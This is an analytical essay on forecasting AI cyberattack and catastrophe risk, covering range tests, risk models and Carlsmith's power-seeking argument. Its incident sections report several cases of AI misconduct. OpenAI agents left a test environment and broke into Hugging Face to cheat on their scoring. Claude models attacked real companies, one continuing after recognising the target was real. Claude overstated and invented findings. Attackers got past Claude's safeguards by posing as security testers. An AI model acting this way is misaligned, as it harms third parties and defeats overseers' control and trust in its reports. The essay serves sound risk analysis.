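On this network, two models could find and combine the steps of an attack without help. This answers one objection to composition arguments about AI, that a model might be able to do each step but not find and join them on its own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but this doesn't quite show that it always succeeds, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20. Even 78% would be a high success rate for a whole attack.

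Single-task scores would not have predicted such a sharp difference between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% and 85% on two of Irregular's groups of tasks, yet it never completed Zero Energy. Thesis9 reports that the institute thought the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. Its failures under the tested conditions therefore don't set a limit on what it could do.

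The other conditions affect different parts of the chain. The cyber safeguards were switched off, so the result doesn't include the work of getting past them. The range ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. A model could therefore spend 15 hours inside the network with no risk of a security team removing it.

The models also had an unintended head start. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a configuration error let them reach protected internal services without first taking over the outside machines. They had no login details, but the institute treated their starting point as equivalent to an existing foothold. In terms of the chain rule, the result estimates the chance of completing the attack given that an intruder is already partly inside. If an outsider could get that far half the time, and the remaining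 steps always worked, the whole attack would succeed 50% of the time. The institute plans to test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately on the next version of the range.

The network was also easier to attack than many real ones in some ways and harder in others. The institute had turned off some Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates. But the network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, so it had fewer ways in than a typical company's network. The institute thinks better supporting software, more money or human guidance could improve the models' results. Nobody has measured how much each of these conditions matters, so their combined effect is unknown.

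Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", while the institute describes the same model defeating a hardened network. Differences between the targets help to explain this apparent contradiction, since the institute's network, Zero Energy, had strong defences but not every current one. The difference matters because OpenAI includes new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets among the criteria for its highest cyber risk rating.

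### Live networks and active defenders

A test on a live network includes the odd configurations and forgotten machines that simulations tend to leave out. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals and several AI agents to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine genuine weaknesses, and 82% of its reports were valid.

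This study used a more realistic setting than Zero Energy but tested a less complete attack. Participants scored points for finding weaknesses and showing they were real, and didn't have to carry one operation through to a final goal. The university's staff also knew about the study and let through some activity they would normally have stopped, so the defense wasn't fully realistic even though the network was.

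AI models can also find whole attack chains in systems that weren't built as tests. The AI Security Institute reports that a model, at a cost of under £150, found a way for an ordinary user of a computing system to reach other users' work and data. The model found all five steps of the route and the connections between them, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Because the model started as a legitimate user, the result doesn't show how easily an outsider could get in.

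Tests with active defenders are rarer. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2025) had AI agents attack and defend computers at the same time in 23 contests. The defenders repaired a weakness 54.3% of the time, while the attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the service running, and to 15.2% when they had to prevent every intrusion as well. Under these stricter criteria, the success rates of attackers and defenders did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

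The same contests can therefore seem to favour defenders or neither side, depending on what counts as a successful defence. Defenders responded during the contests, but only initial access was measured, so an attacker who got in hadn't necessarily completed an attack. Zero Energy tested everything after a foothold, but with nobody responding. Combining the two results would be another composition argument. The missing test is a whole attack in which the defenders learn from the early steps and change the later ones.

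The case for such tests has become stronger as models have mastered attacks on undefended systems. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies by the research organisation RAND. In the first, novices and people with technical backgrounds had up to eight hours to solve hacking challenges with the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. Both groups almost never solved the harder challenges, and the improvement from AI was not statistically significant.

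The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. People in the first study had to understand the chatbot's advice and apply it to the next step, but the agent did this itself. The earlier result on how much chatbots help people was therefore no longer a good guide to what a novice could achieve.

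One of the agents also used progress that a different model had left on the same system, which saved it time and money. Testers need to prevent this, because it gives the agent a head start much like the one in Zero Energy. Defenders should worry about it too, since an intruder may be able to skip some steps if a company has only partly cleaned up after an earlier one. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders and note that AI may also improve defence. The British government has begun trying this in its own organisations, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes.

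### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Even a good range test doesn't measure the yearly risk to real companies, which also depends on how many people attack, how often they try and how much damage they do. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to estimate all of these. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts used information from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to estimate probabilities in a model of a real attack.

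Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Experts in a Delphi study then estimated how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change an attacker's chances. In a Delphi study, participants make estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The researchers also asked AI models to play the part of experts.

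A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose that, without AI, an attacker has a 50%, 40%, 60% and 50% chance at four successive steps, each given success at the one before. The whole attack then has a 6% chance. If experts think a model would raise the first three figures to 70%, 60% and 70%, the chance becomes 14.7%, or about two and a half times as high. The expected yearly loss is then

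number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, experts give a range for each estimate instead of a single figure. A computer then draws one value from each range and combines them, repeating this thousands of times. The results give a range for the final answer and show which estimates affect it most. Companies could then spend their research money on those estimates.

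The weakest part is the expert's judgement that a benchmark score corresponds to a certain chance of success at a real step. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how little single tasks may reveal about a whole operation. If the same score leads every expert to overestimate the AI-assisted chance of success at each of four steps by 20%, the result will be about twice as high as it should be. The simulation won't correct this, because it draws from the experts' own ranges. A benchmark that models have nearly solved also can't distinguish a model that barely passes every task from one that could do much harder ones.

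Like attack trees and the models of nuclear terrorism, these models are more useful for comparing attacks and finding where experts disagree than for predicting losses. If experts disagree about one step, a range test might settle the question.

### Success rate and task length

A simpler approach ignores the individual steps and predicts success from the length of the task. The constant-hazard model assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of work. If h is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

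0.5^(t / h).

Testers usually measure task length, t, by how long a skilled person would need. If an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time (an h of one hour), it would complete two-hour tasks 25% of the time and four-hour tasks about 6% of the time. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. The arithmetic is the same as for a chain of equal, independent steps.

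The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, compared the model with results that METR had collected, mainly on software tasks. The model fitted the AI agents' results fairly well. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer, which Ord suggested may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

The model can still hold when an agent corrects its mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 5% of steps and every error ends the attempt, it will complete 20 steps 36% of the time. If it notices and repairs four errors in five, only 1% of steps end the attempt, and it will complete 20 steps 82% of the time. Its success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but much more slowly.

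The constant-hazard model doesn't hold if an agent can go back and try other routes until its budget runs out. On Zero Energy, the successful AI models tested ideas and discarded those that failed, so a long run might include many errors that did no lasting harm. Extra time then gives the agent more chances to succeed, rather than adding to the risk of failure as it does in the constant-hazard model. That model also fails when a task has a single difficult step, because a short task that includes the step may be harder than a long task that doesn't.

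Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports the AI Security Institute's estimate that the length of the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete doubles about every five months. Under the constant-hazard model, a task with a 25% success rate today would have a 50% rate after five months, 71% after ten and 84% after fifteen. This forecast would be risky for a particular attack, because if one bottleneck caused most of the failures, the success rate might hardly change for a year and then jump once a model could pass it.

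The constant-hazard model may suit attacks on defended networks better, because an attacker can't undo an alarm once somebody has acted on it. Suppose a security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and throwing them out. An attack that took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would have about a 20% chance of finishing. One that took 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would have about a 1% chance, even though both models succeeded in every completed run when nobody was watching.

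## What did the AI-run intrusions of 2025 and 2026 settle?

On Zero Energy, AI models attacked a simulated network that nobody was defending. Between September 2025 and July 2026, AI systems also broke into real organisations, at least one of which fought back. These intrusions provide a check on earlier predictions.

### Three predictions

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that AI would ease the trade-off between how many people an attacker can target and how carefully each attack is prepared. Careful attacks take skilled labour, so an attacker could prepare them for only a few people or send a crude attack to thousands. If AI supplied that labour, an attacker could carry out careful attacks on a large scale.

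In April 2025, Mark Stockley of the security company Malwarebytes told MIT Technology Review that AI agents would eventually carry out most cyberattacks. He argued that the supply of skilled people limits how many companies ransomware gangs can attack, but that once an agent can do the job, a gang needs only money to repeat it a hundred times.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more doubtful. In its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would need to stay involved. On the scale that British intelligence assessments use, "unlikely" means roughly a 25% to 35% chance.

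The NCSC's forecast is the easiest to score because it has a deadline, though people can still argue about what counts as "advanced". Stockley gave no date, so a quiet year could not have proved the prediction wrong. Herley found the same problem with security warnings in general.

### PromptLock, an attack without a victim

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment. PromptLock used a language model to write parts of its code as it ran. ESET found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking.

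About a week later, ESET updated its account. Researchers at New York University had built the program for an academic study, *Ransomware 3.0*, and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. No criminal had used it on anyone.

ESET had said from the start that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, and that it had not seen it in an attack. That caveat was less newsworthy than the label "first AI-powered ransomware", and a file on VirusTotal gives little indication of whether a criminal or a doctoral student wrote it. The study showed that a language model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish in a laboratory. Readers who took it for a crime placed it sixth instead of fourth on the scale from bare assertion to actual attack, a mistake they could have avoided by asking who the victim was.

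### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them, which Anthropic did not name. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating, closing accounts and warning the targets.

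Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and built the system that gave Claude its tasks. They got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. After that, they stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack or to decide which data to take.

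That percentage measures how much of the work the AI did, not how much the attack depended on that work. Suppose a thief's assistant copies the key, watches the guard and carries out the cash, while the thief chooses the jeweller's and says when to go in. The assistant did most of the work, but that doesn't show the assistant could rob a shop alone.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

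Outside experts doubted parts of the account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, a security consultant who found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Other critics compared Claude to decades-old hacking tools and pointed out how few of the 30 attacks had worked. Several complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that let other defenders check whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

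The complaint about missing indicators is the most serious, because without them nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. Tentler's doubt is harder to defend now, since AI systems did more with less help in 2026. But those later intrusions can't confirm the 80% to 90% figure, because it describes a different attack and Anthropic is still the only source for it.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

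The next case had much better evidence. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the infrastructure behind its live service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the attacker because the company did not know who it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack with reduced safeguards, and they had left the test environment.

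Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, according to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) counts about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. The summary refers to a single agent, but METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

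These agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories, and opened five customer datasets. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from one worker to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of them already had the piece of text they needed, so the intrusion did nothing for their scores. They carried on because they expected the marking to be stricter than it was.

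Hugging Face found the intrusion first, when an AI system that sifts its security alerts connected several suspicious signals. The company cut off the agents on 13 July. OpenAI's first announcement said that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to its later timeline, the alert that started its investigation came on 19 July and concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected this to Hugging Face only on 20 July. An earlier alert, on 27 June, had led them to agents misbehaving in the same test, but they had decided they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings.

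Outsiders can have more confidence in this case than in the espionage campaign because two companies investigated separately and their records matched. When OpenAI sent Hugging Face the stolen login details it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. A company that sells AI models may gain from making them sound powerful, but OpenAI had little to gain from the embarrassing admission that its models had broken into another company without anyone at OpenAI noticing.

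The Hugging Face incident meets the definition of an end-to-end demonstration for an attacker with OpenAI's resources. The agents started inside OpenAI's test environment and obtained private test material from Hugging Face, and no person carried out or approved the steps between. They combined login details that users had left exposed online with previously unreported flaws. Agents in hundreds of separate runs shared their discoveries, and OpenAI says the agents mainly responsible used an extremely large amount of computation. The incident doesn't show how far an attacker with one agent and a small budget would get.

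Hugging Face was also a defended target, up to a point. Its controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of passwords and keys, by Dubach's count, and its staff eventually removed the agents. But the intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each case, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

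| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Not yet examined in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
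| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |

Each run involved one copy of Claude working alone for 10 to 34 hours. In the three cases from July, the models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and exploited no complex flaws. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing. These organisations missed simple attacks for weeks or months, whereas Hugging Face caught a large and inventive one within days. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that both disclosures show that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. McKerchar works for Sophos, which sells security products, but the weak passwords support this argument.

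Anthropic changed its explanation between the two reports. In July it mainly blamed the faulty setup, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they replayed the run in which the research model had stopped on its own, it continued the attack in most replays, so its restraint may have been luck.

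A possible attack usually becomes likely only if somebody wants to carry it out, but nobody wanted to attack the companies in these incidents. The models reached the companies while pursuing a test score, so an analyst who had listed everyone with a motive would have missed these incidents. All the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

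### How often, against whom, at what cost

The Hugging Face intrusion showed that AI systems can complete a whole intrusion into a real organisation without a person directing the steps. The espionage campaign could not show this, because people made the main decisions and outsiders could not check the evidence. Anthropic's incidents also support the conclusion, though they involved single agents and much weaker targets.

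These incidents don't show how often AI attacks happen or succeed. The six runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic first searched (one in 23,501) don't give a success rate, because the models were told to attack fictional targets and nobody knows how many would have broken into a real company if they had tried. The count also depended on how hard Anthropic looked. Its first search missed the fourth incident, and widening the search to about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious. Dubach makes a similar point about Hugging Face, that one unusual test with reduced safeguards can't show how often agents will do this. Only the espionage campaign has something like a count of attempts. It succeeded against a few of about 30 targets, and Anthropic did not publish the exact number.

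There is also little evidence about defences. The known victims in Anthropic's cases had weak ones, and Hugging Face had better ones but was slow to respond. No AI system in these cases got past a security team that reacted within minutes, as the water utility's staff did when CISA's red team attacked. The cases therefore don't show whether a quick response would have stopped the agents or only made them look for another way in.

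The known harm was modest for intrusions that went so deep. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and one of Anthropic's victims had several hundred rows of data exposed. The victims of the espionage campaign may have lost much more, but the public doesn't know what the group took. The agents looking for test answers had administrator access and permission to change some of Hugging Face's code, but the company found no unauthorised change in anything it released. To argue from that access that agents with a different goal could have caused a disaster would be another composition argument that assumes the most harmful step.

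In February 2026, Gambit Security disclosed a real attack in which the intruder used AI tools. According to an anonymous wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, one person spent about seven weeks attacking nine Mexican government bodies with the help of two AI platforms, on a scale that had previously required a team. The entry is weak evidence, but it fits CISA's report that intruders with AI-driven tools use familiar techniques against more organisations.

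### Which objections survived

The intrusions showed that AI models can join the separate steps of an attack on a real network, where nobody has arranged for the steps to fit. Before 2026, a sceptic could say that models might manage each step but would fail to join them.

The objection about errors has mostly failed too. Anthropic argued in 2025 that an attacker can't let Claude work unsupervised if it invents results. The agents at Hugging Face also wasted a lot of effort, and sometimes got in each other's way or ignored requests to pause. But a false lead usually only delayed them, because they could test it against the real system and try something else. Errors stop an attack when each one risks ending it, and for most of that weekend the agents' errors didn't carry that risk.

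Read literally, the NCSC's forecast missed by about six months, because the Hugging Face intrusion was automated, ran from start to finish and used previously unknown flaws. Events given a 25% to 35% chance should happen about three times in ten, so this is not a bad miss. The NCSC was also thinking of hostile states and criminals, and the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was a research prototype that no outsider could use. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use with its safeguards on, played a smaller part and drew on discoveries that the prototype's agents had shared. People were still in charge of both the espionage campaign and the Mexican one, so neither contradicts the forecast if it is read as applying to spies and criminals.

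Critics of the espionage report were right that Claude had relied on familiar tools, and CISA's report suggests that other intruders who use AI do too. But AI is no longer limited to familiar methods, because OpenAI's agents found new flaws in systems whose source code they had not seen. The reliance on familiar tools was never very reassuring either. If a familiar attack works on one company in a hundred, a gang that can try only 50 companies will probably get into none or one, while a gang that can try 5,000 can expect to get into about 50. Brundage and colleagues had predicted a change in cost and scale, and one person attacking nine government bodies is an example, if the wiki is right. Stockley's claim that agents will carry out most attacks remains open, because a handful of known cases can't show agents' share of all attacks.

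The objection that has held up best is that ordinary defences still work. It is strongest for simple attacks like those in Anthropic's July report, which relied on weak passwords and other basic gaps that good practice would close. It is weaker for a target like Hugging Face, because no company can install a fix for a flaw that nobody has reported. The useful precautions there were those that limit an intruder who is already inside, such as blocking access to stored keys and having somebody on call at the weekend.

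## How do arguments about AI catastrophe get from steps to outcome?

Hugging Face's staff could work out from their records what OpenAI's agents had done. No such record supports arguments that AI could permanently take power from humanity or kill everyone, and nobody can safely produce one.

Arguments about AI catastrophe are even harder to check than arguments about nuclear terrorism. Many of the steps are decisions by companies, governments and customers, who may change course when they see the early steps succeed. The attacker may also be an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so even an expert on current models has to guess what it could do and what it would aim for.

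### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out every step of one such argument and assigns a probability to each. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. The argument concerns APS systems, his term for AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best people at some task that brings power, such as scientific research or hacking. It also makes and carries out plans, and its model of the world includes what it would gain from power over people. Carlsmith worries about one kind of misalignment, in which faults in a system's objectives lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

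Each percentage in the middle column assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
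| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By an existential catastrophe, Carlsmith roughly means an event that drastically reduces the value of any future humanity could realistically have.

He found the third premise the hardest to judge. Developers can't directly choose a system's objectives with current methods, and competition may push them to release something they don't fully trust. But ordinary testing should catch many problems, unless the system hides them, and 50 years is a long time to find better methods. On the fifth premise, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the loss of everything. On his figures, AI has about a 14% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster of this kind by 2070, and most such disasters would not lead to the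 final outcome.

Carlsmith treats his numbers as rough. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the resulting probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also notes that most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, which may have influenced him.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Growing confidence that the technology is coming can't fully explain the change, because even if the first two premises were certain, his original figures for the other four would multiply to only 9.9%. He must have raised at least one of those four, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't need all six premises.

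### Where the reviewers part ways

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the argument, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the probabilities that 12 of them gave. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002%, or about one in five million, to more than 77%. The reviewers include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast AI progress; Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance; the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad; and an anonymous engineer on an AI research team.

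| | Possible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Power lost | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
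| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is higher, and the multiple-stage fallacy was among his objections to the method.

Thorstad's estimate is so low almost entirely because of the figures for two premises, that alignment is hard and that people would lose power permanently. Replacing those two figures with Carlsmith's raises the total to 0.7%. The other estimates in the table differ most on whether the technology is possible and whether it will do a trillion dollars of damage, with the highest figure at least nine times the lowest on each. The highest is about five times the lowest on alignment and three times on the loss of power. The estimates hardly differ on incentives or on whether permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe.

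Two people can also reach the same total for different reasons. Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, but Wallace doubted that anyone would build the systems by 2070, while the engineer expected them to be built and thought people would prevent serious damage. If the systems were certain to be built by then and all other estimates stayed the same, Wallace's total would rise to 17%, the engineer's to 2.5%, and Carlsmith's to 8%.

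In 2023, Carlsmith added reviews from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. As a group, they rated the first three premises as more likely than Carlsmith had and the last three as much less likely, giving the loss of power 5%. Their overall estimate was 1%, although their group figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%. The gap presumably arises because forecasters who gave a high figure for one premise tended to give high figures for others, and averaging each premise separately hides that pattern.

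### Many ways to fail

The highest estimate came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares disputes Carlsmith's probabilities and suspects him of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting an outcome into many steps makes it seem too unlikely. If each step has a probability of about 50%, six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between them.

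Carlsmith had also tried a three-step version of his six-step argument, and 65% × 35% × 20% again comes to about 5%. This only weakly supports the original figure, because he had already chosen his six numbers and tried to keep the versions consistent. Soares gave the same three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, but his quick guesses for all six steps gave 69%. The number of steps evidently matters, but not enough to explain the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares is also much more pessimistic about the technical problem and about how people will respond to early accidents.

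Soares also objects to Carlsmith listing what has to happen for a catastrophe, which means humanity escapes if any step fails. He prefers to list what has to happen for humanity to survive. In one illustration, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

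This choice can change the estimate enormously. An analyst who gives each of six steps towards catastrophe a 50% chance will put catastrophe at 1.6%. If the same analyst gives each of six requirements for survival a 50% chance, survival comes out at 1.6%. The two results have to add up to 100%, so at least one list has the wrong numbers. Soares recommends making both lists and working out why they disagree, which seems right whatever one thinks of his own estimate.

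Both lists can describe the same world. A single AI system trying to take control has to get past every barrier, but people are safe only if every such system fails. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the technical problem is instead either easy for all of them or hard for all of them, the chance could remain 5%. Carlsmith allows for many developers by asking whether "some" systems will do the damage, but a reader who pictures one careful company at each step will estimate too low a probability.

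In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) gives a longer list of requirements for avoiding ruin. They include enough time before a rival catches up, researchers who notice every lethal problem in advance, and managers who can tell a real solution from a fake one. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

Soares concedes that these requirements are correlated, since competent companies and governments would be more likely to meet all of them, so multiplying their probabilities would make survival look too unlikely. He accepts that a sudden improvement in competence would undo his argument, but doesn't expect one, and cites the American government's response to Covid. Carlsmith, replying to the earlier review, points to nuclear power, where far smaller disasters such as Three Mile Island brought a severe reaction.

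A reader called titotal pointed out that the list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which is itself a disputed step. In attack-tree terms, Soares had looked carefully for ways that defences could fail but left out a requirement for the attacker.

Some routes to disaster, such as misuse and concentration of power, don't involve a rogue AI. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes how precautions against one route can make another worse. If governments restrict the most capable models to a few trusted organisations, fewer people can misuse them, but those organisations gain more power over everyone else. An analyst who assumes a precaution blocks one route therefore has to reassess the others too.

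### What the routes have in common

A long list of routes to catastrophe is much less alarming if every route depends on the same unlikely step. If there is only a 5% chance that any AI system will seek power on a catastrophic scale, the total risk from such systems can't exceed 5%, however many ways they might seek it. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usual case for Carlsmith's third and fourth premises depends on a claim of this kind.

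The argument for AI catastrophe depends on a strong form of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad separates three versions. In the weakest, power would be useful for many goals. In a stronger one, many intelligent systems will actually pursue it. In the strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument requires the strongest version, but its defenders often argue only for a weaker one. Showing that something is useful doesn't show that an agent will pursue it by any means. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

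A common defence of the strongest version of the argument is that developers can't specify goals precisely. Trainers rewarded one system for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but says none comes close to the scale required for catastrophe, and many involve very simple systems. Misalignment can also be minor, as in a system that values green tea slightly too highly. Thorstad told the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

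That exchange is weak evidence about how a model will act, because a model that can explain why an action is wrong may still take it. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued the attack, though nothing it did was close to the scale of disempowering humanity.

Other defenders use mathematics. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, most possible sets of values favour keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on can lead to any of nine others. If someone assigns values to the ten outcomes at random, there is a nine in ten chance that the best one requires staying on.

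Thorstad replies that developers don't assign values at random. There are more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to rob her. He also imagines adding a large region of harmless states, called Dreamland, which a system can enter but never leave. By the same counting argument, most systems would end up there, so adding it would be an easy remedy. If a sophisticated system would recognise the trick, then counting outcomes is a poor guide to its behaviour.

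These are good objections to the theorem as a forecast. But showing that the arguments for a premise fall short doesn't show that the premise is false. Someone persuaded by Thorstad should return to whatever they would have believed without those arguments, which may be far from the 0.1% he gave for difficult alignment in his earlier review. The objections also don't apply to disasters in which people use AI to seize power, because the dangerous goal in those cases is human.

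Some other sceptics doubt that anyone can build sufficiently powerful systems by 2070. Others question the last premise, for instance because AI successors might be wiser than humans. The reviewers' figures suggest that this second dispute has little effect on most people's overall estimates.

### Extinction or loss of control?

Writers can easily change the outcome of an argument without noticing. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, criticizes warnings for rarely defining either the danger or the loss. He treats risk as the hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is, and he objects that "AI" is too vague to serve as the hazard. The phrase "similarly bad outcomes" in his title is also vague, since few outcomes are obviously as bad as extinction. Carlsmith's chain ends with people losing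 power, which some or all of them might survive.
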